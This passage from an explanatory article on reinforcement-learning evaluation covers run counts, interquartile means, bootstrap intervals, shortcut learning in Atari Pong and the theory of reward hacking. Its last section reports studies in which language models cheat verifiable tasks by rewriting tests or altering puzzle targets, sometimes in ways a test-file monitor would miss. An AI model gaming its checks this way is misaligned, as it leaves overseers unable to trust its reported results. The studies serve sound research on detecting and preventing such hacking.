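runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to the training of language models, where the success rate varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

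Large gains need far fewer runs. *MLToolBench* (2026) compares two ways of training a language model to do machine learning tasks, with three seeds each. One averaged 47.9% with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the other 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.6. Three runs each are plenty for a gap of about 21 points. However, all six runs started from the same partly trained model, so the standard deviations leave out any variation from the earlier training.

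The calculation also assumes that scores cluster around an average, which is wrong for tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the learning algorithm that *RLDISCOVER* (2026) tests either succeeds with a return of about −130 or fails with exactly −200. Three runs averaged −178.6 because two of them failed, while ten runs of the same program averaged −144.9, with eight successes. If the true success rate is 80%, three runs will include two or more failures about one time in ten. For a task like this, the number of successes is more informative than the average return.

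Detecting rare failures takes the most runs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 training seeds, and when all 50 succeed, it gives a 95% interval for the true success rate of 92.9% to 100%, so the method could still fail as often as about one time in 14. By the same formula, the failure rate could be up to 28% after ten successes in ten runs, and up to 43% after five in five.

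### One hundred runs of each Atari agent

Most papers on the 26 games of Atari 100k had reported three or five runs. To test how reliable conclusions from so few runs are, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms descended from Rainbow (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. Scores are again scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1.

They then imitated a typical paper by drawing a few runs from the 100, averaging each game's scores and taking the median over the 26 games. They did this 100,000 times for each algorithm and sample size. The medians varied so much that some published comparisons were unreliable. For example, OTR's published score was higher than DER's, but the 100 runs suggested DER might be the better algorithm.

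The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose a benchmark has three games, and an agent always scores 0 on the first and 0.3 on the second. On the third, it is equally likely to score 0 or 1, so its true average is 0.5. The median of the three true averages is 0.3. With one run per game, the median is 0 if the agent scores 0 on the third game and 0.3 if it scores 1, so the expected median is 0.15. The expected median rises to 0.275 with five runs and approaches 0.3 as the number of runs grows.

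On Atari 100k, the size and direction of this bias depended on the algorithm. SPR's expected median changed by 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, compared with its lead of 0.08 over DrQ (with standard test settings). Comparing a five-run median with one from a different number of runs can therefore mislead even when neither median is unusually high or low by chance.

Agarwal and colleagues found that medians on this benchmark need 50 to 100 runs, rather than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough. Most projects can't do nearly that many. To test this, they compared SPR with an imaginary algorithm whose scores were SPR's raised by a fixed percentage. It took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% one. Even 100 runs may be too few for a 10% improvement, because two sets of 100 runs of SPR itself could differ by 20%.

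### The best score and the final score

An agent's score goes up and down during training, so the result depends on when the researcher measures it. Researchers usually test the agent at the end. The CURL paper instead reported the highest of ten scores taken during training and compared it with DER's score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues took DER's highest score in the same way, it was far above CURL's published one. DER also scored higher when they tested both algorithms at the end of training, so the mismatched measurements had reversed the published ranking.

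In Nagarajan and colleagues' Breakout runs where only the starting weights varied, the agents averaged 108.6 at the end of training, but the average of each agent's best test score was 131.2, or 21% higher.

As in tuning, reporting the best score favors erratic methods. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, a typical DQN agent's return had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points across late tests, depending on the task and the version of DQN. For the new method, the standard deviation was at most 0.6. If ten tests were independent, taking the best would add about 32 points to the score of an agent with a standard deviation of 21, and less than 1 point for an agent with 0.6. Nearby tests of the same agent are not fully independent, so the real gap would be smaller. Averaging the last several tests reduces the fluctuations without favoring either agent.

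The score for SUNRISE, another Atari method, used the best of eight groups of settings, chosen separately for each game. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this selection for DER by varying a dummy setting that had no effect, and DER's score rose enough to account for much of SUNRISE's lead.

Some researchers defend reporting the maximum because anyone who needs a good agent can train several and keep the best. Agarwal and colleagues reply that "train ten and keep the best" is a different algorithm, and that one batch of ten is only a single run of it. A fair test would train many batches of ten for both the new method and the baseline, choose the best agent in each batch on one set of test games, and score it on another.

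### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing a benchmark with the interquartile mean (IQM). To calculate it, the researcher pools the scores from every run on every game, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Suppose there are eight scores:

0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9, 5.5

The mean is 8.0/8 = 1.0, which is human level, although seven of the eight scores are below it. The median is 0.3, halfway between 0.1 and 0.5. The IQM drops the two zeros, one 0.9 and the 5.5, and averages the other four scores: (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9)/4 = 0.4. If the top score were 55 instead of 5.5, the mean would rise to 7.2, while the median and the IQM would stay the same.

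The IQM varies less from sample to sample than the median because it uses half of the scores rather than one or two in the middle. It is also much less biased. SPR's expected median on Atari 100k changed by about 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, while its expected IQM changed by only 0.006.

The IQM works best with many scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to runs on a single task, where the IQM drops a quarter of the runs, rounded down, from each end. With nine runs it drops the best two and the worst two, but with three runs it drops none, so it is just the mean and does not protect against an outlier.

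Ignoring the extremes also hides failures. Suppose 15 of 20 runs score 1 and the other 5 learn nothing and score 0. The IQM drops all five failures along with five successes, so it is 1.0, the same as for a method that never fails. On a benchmark of many games, the lowest quarter of scores may come mostly from the hardest games. An algorithm could then improve substantially on those games without changing its IQM, as long as its scores there stay in the bottom quarter.

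Agarwal and colleagues suggest other measures to report alongside it. The mean of the lowest quarter of scores is 0 in the eight-score example, which makes the failures obvious. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, usually 1, with scores above the target counted as a shortfall of 0. In the example, it is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/8 = 0.56.

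### Bootstrap intervals and performance profiles

An IQM from a few runs still needs a confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues use the stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much the IQM would change with new runs by drawing repeatedly from the existing ones. For five runs on each of 26 games, it works like this:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from that game's five runs, putting each score back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
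2. Calculate the IQM of the 130 scores.
3. Repeat this 50,000 times.
4. Sort the 50,000 results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means the program draws scores separately for each game, so every game keeps its share of the sample. Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against 200 runs of DER. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but they were too narrow with three.

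For a single game the bootstrap needs many more runs, and for many of the 26 games even 30 were not enough. The bootstrap only resamples the observed scores. If an agent fails on 20% of runs, five runs will include no failures about a third of the time, and the interval will then not account for the possibility of failure.

The interval also describes new runs on the same games, not performance on other games. When Agarwal and colleagues drew the games at random as well, the intervals became much wider.

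A performance profile shows all the scores instead of summarizing them. For every level τ, it plots the fraction of runs that score above τ. In the eight-score example, 75% of runs score above 0, 50% above 0.1, 37.5% above 0.5 and 12.5% above 0.9. The fraction then stays at 12.5% until τ reaches 5.5, which shows that a single run is responsible for the high mean. The profile also shows that a quarter of the runs did not score above 0.

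If one algorithm's curve is always above another's, that algorithm is better by any sensible summary. More often the curves cross. On the full Atari benchmark of 200 million frames, IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human level but fewer above lower thresholds. Which algorithm is better then depends on whether the user cares more about reaching very high scores or avoiding low ones.

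These methods made several published advances look less certain. The intervals for C51 and a well-tuned DQN overlapped on Atari, although researchers had considered C51 substantially better. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their developers claimed to have improved on.

### Whether to test for significance

Researchers disagree about whether to use significance tests in comparisons. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, in papers from 2018 and 2019, explained how to use these tests in reinforcement learning and how to calculate the number of runs the tests require. UPMC's university course slides, *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, teach this approach and cite the 2018 paper. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval for the size of the improvement instead of using these tests.

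Their main objection is that a significance test reduces the evidence to a yes or no, which people often misread. In their own data, SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs. A reader might have concluded that there was no improvement, but more runs showed that there was one. The opposite mistake is also possible, since even a trivial improvement becomes significant with enough runs.

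McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested a program that searches web applications for security holes. When they gave it a more detailed description of its situation, the share of holes it found rose from 75.2% (95% interval 59.4 to 90.9) to 85.3% (76.7 to 94.0), with 20 runs in each condition. They call the improvement significant. But if the two sets of runs are independent, the interval for the difference is about 10.1 ± √(15.8² + 8.7²) points, or roughly −8 to 28. This includes zero, so a test at the 5% level would not find a significant difference. The interval also shows that the change could be a large improvement or a modest loss, so more runs would be worthwhile.

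The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A confidence interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test is significant, so a reader can get the test result from the interval, but not the other way round. Colas and colleagues wrote about comparing algorithms on one task, while Agarwal and colleagues wanted to summarize a whole benchmark, where pooling the games makes the bootstrap more reliable.

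For reporting a result, the interval seems the better choice because it includes the size of the effect. The testing approach is more useful for planning, since it makes researchers decide in advance what difference they want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong. It also deals directly with two problems that intervals don't solve by themselves:

- **Many comparisons.** If two identical algorithms compete on 26 games, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. The UPMC slides teach the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold for each game would become 0.05/26 = 0.0019. Reading 26 separate intervals and picking out the ones that exclude zero carries the same risk.
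- **Stopping early.** A researcher who adds one seed at a time and stops as soon as the result is significant will get too many false alarms. The slides recommend AdaStop, a method designed for adding seeds one at a time.

### How many runs papers report now

Agarwal and colleagues found that five runs or fewer had been common since DQN in 2015. More recent counts cover only parts of the field, but they suggest that many papers still don't repeat training at all. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on methods for working out which parts of a language model's output deserve credit for a reward:

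| Evidence of uncertainty | Papers |
|---|---|
| Repeated training | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation only | 7 |
| Bootstrap of the evaluation only | 1 |
| Significance test only | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 |
| None reported | 21 |

Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning tasks repeated training, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents that act over several steps. The 42 papers were not a random sample, so these shares may not hold for language model research in general.

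McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that applied deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. They found that 38 of the papers (58%) had no discussion of multiple training runs, and 22 had a proper analysis of the variation. They recommend at least 5 runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

Practice varies widely even among careful papers. *CIG* (2026), which proposes an exploration method, uses five seeds and describes the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals as the "community accepted way" to get significant results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* went from three seeds to nine, but had to shorten the experiments in all but one environment to make the extra runs feasible. Researchers seem to have adopted the recommended statistics faster than they have increased the number of runs. Five runs on a large benchmark can give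 a usable interval for the whole set of tasks, but they provide little information about any single task and almost none about how often training fails.

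## Checking the learned behavior against the score

A narrow confidence interval from many runs shows that training will probably produce the same score again. It doesn't show how the agent earns that score, and an agent can score well without the skill the task is supposed to measure.

### Scores that odd behavior can earn

When a Swimmer robot earns its points by flailing instead of swimming, its learning curve still rises and levels off as it would if the robot had learned to swim. Videos of the trained agents show the difference, and Henderson and colleagues recommend publishing them along with the returns.

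The statistics from the previous section can't reveal this problem. PPO's average score on Swimmer had a narrow confidence interval, but an agent can score higher than that average by flailing, so the result isn't evidence that PPO's agents could swim.

DDPG's average on Hopper is misleading too. DDPG had learned to stay upright until the time limit, and a reader could mistake its average for slow but competent hopping. The average was higher than the reward for staying upright alone, so some runs presumably moved forward as well.

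In both cases the reward formula itself rewards the unwanted behavior, and a short video shows it. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a good reward formula, and a video may then show no problem.

### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores a point when the other misses. The agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other. The reward is the points won minus the points lost, so it matches the goal exactly.

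Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can play Pong well by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game moves that paddle to follow the ball, so the two are at close to the same height almost all the time. An agent that moves toward the opponent's paddle therefore chooses nearly the same actions as one that moves toward the ball. Both earn nearly the same return, so training does little to favor following the ball. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right one.

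Hiding the opponent's paddle revealed the shortcut. The opponent still played and the ball moved as before, but the agent could no longer even catch the ball.

Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice, had not revealed the problem. In the ordinary game, they seemed to show sensible reasons for each move. A map can show that an object matters but not how the agent uses it, and a good player might have reason to watch the opponent too.

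Delfosse and colleagues also built agents called SCoBots, which base their decisions on quantities a person can read, such as the vertical distance between two objects. This let them correct the behavior by removing the distance between the two paddles from the agent's inputs. The fix supports their explanation, since an agent that failed only because the screen looked different would not have needed this particular change.

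### Why make a game easier?

The same research group developed HackAtari, a program for altering Atari games. The first version (*HackAtari*, 2024) offered 50 variations on 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) then used HackAtari for a larger comparison of agents and people, on 32 variations of 17 games.

HackAtari edits the console's memory while an Atari game runs. The game stores changing quantities, such as the positions of cars or paddles, in a few bytes of that memory. If HackAtari keeps writing the same number into the byte for a car's position, the car stands still while the rest of the game runs as usual. This doesn't require rewriting the game's code.

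Most earlier tests of robustness made tasks harder. People also do worse on harder tasks, so a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. Simplifying the game rules out that explanation. An agent that has learned to cross a road by avoiding traffic should have no trouble when the traffic stops, so a large drop in its score suggests that it learned something else.

On the study's web page, Delfosse and Blüml give two examples of simple tasks on which agents fail: crossing a road where no cars are driving, and catching the ball in Pong against an easier opponent. This opponent's paddle stops moving once it has returned the ball, so it no longer follows the ball when the agent has to get into position.

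The easier Pong is in one respect a better test than the hidden paddle. Hiding an object produces a screen unlike any the agent saw in training, and a network may fail just because the screen looks strange. When the paddle stops instead, every object still looks the same, and only the way the objects move together changes.

### How far the scores fell

The agents received no further training on the altered games. The table shows two agents' average scores on Pong. DQN is the familiar Atari algorithm, and IMPALA learns from many copies of a game running in parallel. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21.

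| Agent | Original Pong | Easier Pong | Relative change | Performance retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −179% | 15% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −33% | 90% |

DQN won the original game by roughly 21 to 2 but lost the easier version, which had a weaker opponent, by roughly 6 to 21. IMPALA kept most of its performance. DQN therefore went from leading IMPALA by 10 points to trailing it by 21. Someone who chose an agent by its benchmark score would have chosen the one that had learned less about the ball. A single game doesn't show that IMPALA is more robust in general, though.

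The last two columns are different ways of expressing the same drop. The relative change divides the difference between the two scores by the original score. It works for a game like Breakout, where the lowest possible score is 0, but in Pong it gives a loss of 179%, which is hard to interpret. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measure the retained performance instead:

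(score on the variation − lowest possible score) / (score on the original − lowest possible score)

For DQN this is (−15 + 21)/(19 + 21) = 6/40, or 15%. A reader who compares drops from different papers needs to know which formula each paper used.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested people to check that the simplified games were easy to adapt to. They recruited 160 participants and kept the results of 128. Unlike the agents, the participants did not perform much worse on the simplified games.

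The participants had an advantage over the agents because they could play each test variation for 15 minutes. They could notice a change and adjust, while the agents had to use a fixed policy. But 15 minutes is only 54,000 frames, less than a seventh of the training allowed by Atari 100k, the benchmark for learning from little data, so agents would have to learn unusually fast to benefit much from the same allowance. Giving agents those 54,000 frames would make the comparison fairer. It would also separate having learned the right skill from recovering quickly when the old one fails, two abilities that the study combines.

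People also know what balls and roads are before they start playing. The results therefore show that agents and people handle a changed game differently, but not how much of that difference is due to the learning algorithm rather than people's earlier experience.

### Rebuilding the games

In the game Kangaroo, HackAtari can stop monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are not stored in the memory it edits. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change any rule or image in the code.

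They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them, without further training, on modified versions. Scores rose on a few modifications but fell on most, including simplifications and changes that only replaced the images of objects. This study shares three authors with the 2025 study, so it is not an independent replication, but it does show that the shortcuts aren't limited to games modified by memory editing. With only three seeds per game, the confidence intervals may be too narrow.

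The JAXtari paper notes that its rebuilt games look and play like the originals, and agents learn them at a similar pace, yet an agent trained on one version can't simply be moved to the other. Delfosse and colleagues attribute this to small differences in the code and in the random numbers. If changes that no player would notice can upset a policy, then in every such test, an agent that does worse on a modified game may be sensitive to almost any change rather than reliant on one identifiable shortcut. The Pong result is more convincing than most because the researchers named a specific shortcut, broke it and then repaired it.

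They also warn that a modification is not a fair test if it changes the goal of the game or the best way to play it. An agent that does worse after such a change may still have learned the original game well.

### Is it fair to test an agent on a game it never saw?

An agent trained on ordinary Pong only had to win ordinary Pong. Its opponent always followed the ball, so using the opponent as a guide was a good solution. By Castro's definition of a task, changing how the opponent moves creates a different task, and it seems odd to fault the agent for failing at a task it was never trained on.

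Delfosse and colleagues answer by pointing to what researchers have claimed for these agents. They cite the 2015 DQN paper by Mnih and colleagues, which has "human-level control" in its title. Its abstract says that agents must learn to "generalize past experience to new situations". If that is the goal, a slightly easier Pong is a very mild test of it.

Both sides have a point, because "general" can describe a learning algorithm or a single trained policy. Mnih and colleagues showed that one algorithm, with the same settings, could learn many different games. HackAtari doesn't contradict that result, because it doesn't test whether DQN can learn the easier Pong by training on it. But a score on the training game provides almost no evidence about whether a single trained policy is general.

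How much the shortcut matters therefore depends on the claim. If the agent fails when the opponent stands still, it is still true that DQN reaches 19 on Pong, but false that the agent has learned to track and return the ball. The shortcut may do no harm in a program built for a setting that will never change.

### Giving the agent better inputs or more varied training

Poor vision could explain some of these failures, since most Atari agents must find the objects in raw pixels. Derstroff and colleagues tested agents that received the position of every object directly. They trained two versions of the same network on 13 Atari games, with five seeds each. One version received positions measured from a corner of the screen, and the other received them relative to the player.

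In the game Asterix, the player collects objects such as cauldrons. Suppose the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron is at (1, 5), with the second number measuring distance to the right. Later the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron is at (3, 9). The right move is the same both times, but the network given screen positions receives different numbers and has to learn each case separately. Subtracting the player's position from the cauldron's gives (0, 5) both times.

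On the HackAtari variations, the network given screen positions lost 30% of its performance, while the one given relative positions lost 4%. The relative version also scored higher on the original games, with an interquartile mean of 1.10 against 0.54, where 1 is the level of a human tester. Difficulty locating objects can't be the whole explanation for the drop, because the network that lost 30% was given their exact positions.

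The researchers supplied some of the understanding behind this improvement themselves, by reading the positions from the game's memory and choosing which object to measure from. Relative positions also don't rule out the Pong shortcut in principle, since an agent that knows the distance between its paddle and the opponent's can line them up just as easily.

A more common remedy is to vary the training. Benchmarks such as Procgen and CoinRun generate their levels by program, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others, where it can't do well by memorizing the old layouts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MiniHack, which does the same for small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack.

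But varied levels only stop an agent from relying on patterns that change between levels. If a program generates 10,000 levels and always puts the coin at the far right, an agent can learn to run right and ignore the coin, and it will do just as well on new levels from the same program. Likewise, an agent trained on Pong in a thousand color schemes could still use the shortcut as long as the opponent kept following the ball. A score on unseen levels is better evidence than a score on the training levels, but the reader still has to check what stayed the same across both sets.

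### How to check what an agent has learned

A researcher with a trained agent can make these checks without changing how it was trained:

1. Work out what trivial behavior earns. Run a policy that does nothing, one that acts at random and, for a robot, one that only stays upright. A learned score near one of these figures needs an explanation.
2. Watch recordings of several runs, including low-scoring and typical ones. If one run in five learns an odd behavior, a video of a single run will miss it 80% of the time. Videos of ten runs will miss it only about 11% of the time.
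3. List the features that could guide the agent equally well during training. In Pong, these include the ball and the opponent's paddle. Change one of them and leave the rest alone.
4. Change something that should not matter, such as a color. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests agents on all 25 combinations of five paddle colors and five block colors in Breakout. Even here the choice needs care, because black blocks would be almost invisible against Breakout's black background.
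5. Simplify the task by removing an obstacle or weakening an opponent. For some Atari games, the original mode and difficulty switches also provide ready-made variations.
6. Check that each variation is playable. Ask a few people to try it, or train new agents on it from scratch. If they fail too, the original agent's failure says little about shortcuts.
7. Test every trained agent and not only the best one, since runs of the same program may learn different shortcuts. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests ten agents per algorithm on an altered Breakout after every million training steps, which can also show when in training a weakness appears.
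8. Keep some variations unseen until the method is final, for the same reason that tuned settings need new seeds.
9. Report the original score, the score on each variation and the lowest possible score, so that readers can calculate the drop for themselves. An average over all variations could hide a complete failure on the one that breaks the shortcut.

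## How small changes start or stop reward hacking

The agents that learned Pong by following the opponent's paddle had a reward that matched the goal. In many tasks, though, the reward can only approximate the goal, and training may then push the agent toward behavior nobody wanted. A small change in the reward, the training data or the prompt can determine whether this happens.

### When a proxy gets the order wrong

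Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning these rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, who for simplicity gives the robot one point per room. This proxy ignores the differences between rooms, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. Any two rooms are together worth at least 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and no single room is worth more than 2, so cleaning more rooms is always better.

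Now suppose the kitchen is worth 3. The attic and bedroom together are still worth only 2.5, but the robot gets two points for them and one for the kitchen. The same proxy now gives the worse result a higher score. This happens whenever the kitchen is worth more than 2.5.

The proxy's wrong order does harm only if the robot has to choose between the kitchen and the other two rooms. That could happen if the kitchen takes as long to clean as the other two combined and there isn't time for all three. With enough time, the robot will clean every room.

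Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Ties are allowed, so one point per room was acceptable at first.

They prove that almost no proxy passes this test if the agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same return. In the cleaning robot example, with the kitchen worth 2, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and earns 1 point. A robot that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time is worth only 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 to the owner but earns 1.5 points on average. The proxy that was safe for a robot with fixed plans is therefore hackable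 once the robot can mix them.

Considering only policies that do well on the proxy, or that are nearly deterministic, doesn't remove the problem. But if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, so they don't directly cover a robot whose joints can take any angle.

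This is a very strict standard, and Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Training may never reach the two policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Which policies it reaches depends partly on the optimizer. Skalse and colleagues cite a HalfCheetah agent that learned to cartwheel and outscored earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. A proxy that seemed safe can therefore fail when someone tunes the same program better.

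### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Training on a flawed proxy reward often helps at first but can later do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If these frequencies are coordinates, every policy is a point. The possible points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, because the agent has limited time and must obey the rules of the environment. A policy's expected return is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in which the return rises steadily. The angle between two directions measures how much the two rewards disagree.

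A simplified example has two coordinates, the number of plants a robot waters and the number of windows it washes. The robot has ten minutes, and each plant takes one minute and each window two. Its proxy reward counts only windows. Before training, it waters four plants and stands idle for six minutes. Training then changes its behavior in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage of training | Plants | Windows (proxy) | True value if a window is worth 1 plant | True value if a window is worth 3 plants |
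|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Idle time used up | 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| One more window | 2 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| No plants left | 0 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

While the robot has idle time, it can wash more windows without giving up any plants, so the true value rises along with the proxy. Once the idle time runs out, the robot is on a face of the polytope and can only move along it, giving up two plants for each extra window. If the owner values plants and windows equally, the true value then falls from 7 to 5 while the proxy keeps rising. If a window is worth three plants to the owner, the true value keeps rising too.

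In general, the true reward rises at first if the angle between it and the proxy reward is less than 90°. Training has to change direction each time it reaches a new face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This risk is greater when the angle between the two rewards is larger or when training optimizes the proxy more strongly.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They blended each pair to make proxies at different distances from the true reward, then computed the policies that different amounts of optimization would produce. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often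 a carefully designed proxy would fail.

### When to stop training

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping before the true reward can fall. The designer first has to name θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, which is 1 in the window example. While the robot has idle time, the left side is also 1. After that, one extra window means moving a distance of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, so the left side drops to 0.45. With θ = 45°, the right side is 0.71 and training stops when the idle time runs out. If a plant and a window are worth the same, this is exactly the peak. With θ = 20°, the right side is only 0.34 and training continues, because no true reward that close to the proxy could fall on this face.

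The rule is cautious because it has to protect against every true reward within the angle. If windows are really worth three plants each, stopping with θ = 45° leaves the owner with 13 instead of 15. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment's size and type.

It also relies on a good value for θ. If the designer chooses one that is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgments. Even without calculating an angle, a researcher can use these checks to notice when the proxy and the true reward start to diverge.

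### A few cheating examples

This separation is easy to study in language models when the true reward takes little compute to calculate. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Countdown number puzzle in which the model can tamper with the check.

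The model receives two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other contains the test. The model can solve the puzzle, but it can also change the target to suit an easy expression or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward is a hack.

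Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with RLVR. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

Developers often prepare a model for RLVR by fine-tuning it on solutions from a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Without being told to, o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept (fewer than 200) were hacks.

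Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not hacked, fine-tuned them on data that included a few cheating examples, and trained them with RLVR again. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking on more than 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1-8B still hardly hacked. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. So for this model, the hacking depended on the few cheating examples, not on the fine-tuning itself.

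A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model tries. Suppose a model would hack once in 100,000 attempts, and a training run includes 50,000 attempts. The chance that no hack earns a reward is then 61%. If a few examples raise the rate to one in 1,000, the run will include about 50 hacks, which training can reinforce.

The share of cheating examples may matter more than their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the dataset at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time in all three cases, though it took longer with 5%. With the larger dataset in the earlier experiment, it hacked less than 20% of the time, even though that dataset contained more hacks (about 187, compared with 100 in the 5% case). This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two experiments used different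 amounts of fine-tuning.

The measured rate of hacking also depends on how the tester draws answers from the finished model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next piece of text, but on 85.0% when it sampled from its probabilities. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any fine-tuning, hacked on about 60% either way. The 7B model almost always rewrote the test. The 3B model changed the puzzle and left the test alone, so a monitor that watched only the test file would have missed all of its hacks.

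The hacking rate alone doesn't show whether a remedy also stops the model from solving the real task. When Khalifa and colleagues added a strict instruction not to alter the tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked much less, but it also stopped solving any puzzles. With a milder instruction, it solved around 40% of them. Lowering the reward for detected hacks also reduced hacking, and the model kept improving at the real task.

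### Different answers from different groups

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw across their answer-checking programs. A secure checker also scores every answer, so a gap between the two scores suggests a hack. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems with many variations of reinforcement learning. Hacking increased very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for hacks. Some apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that a weak checker had missed.

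The slow start agrees with the Countdown results, where Qwen3-8B did not hack until it had seen cheating examples. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. The table shows how often two of the models found the exploit.

| Model | Asked to hack | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |

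The two models were about equally able to hack, but GPT-OSS was far more likely to do it unprompted, so EleutherAI continued with GPT-OSS. That makes sense for a group that needs hacking to study, but hacking rates from such experiments can overstate how often hacking arises in ordinary training, because the researchers have selected the models and settings that produce it.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that both Olmo 3 models learned to hack coding tests, but GPT-OSS 20B and 120B did not. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute first fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 artificial documents, such as fake news articles and blog posts, that described three ways to cheat on the tests. They then trained the models on programming problems where those tricks worked, with two seeds per model.

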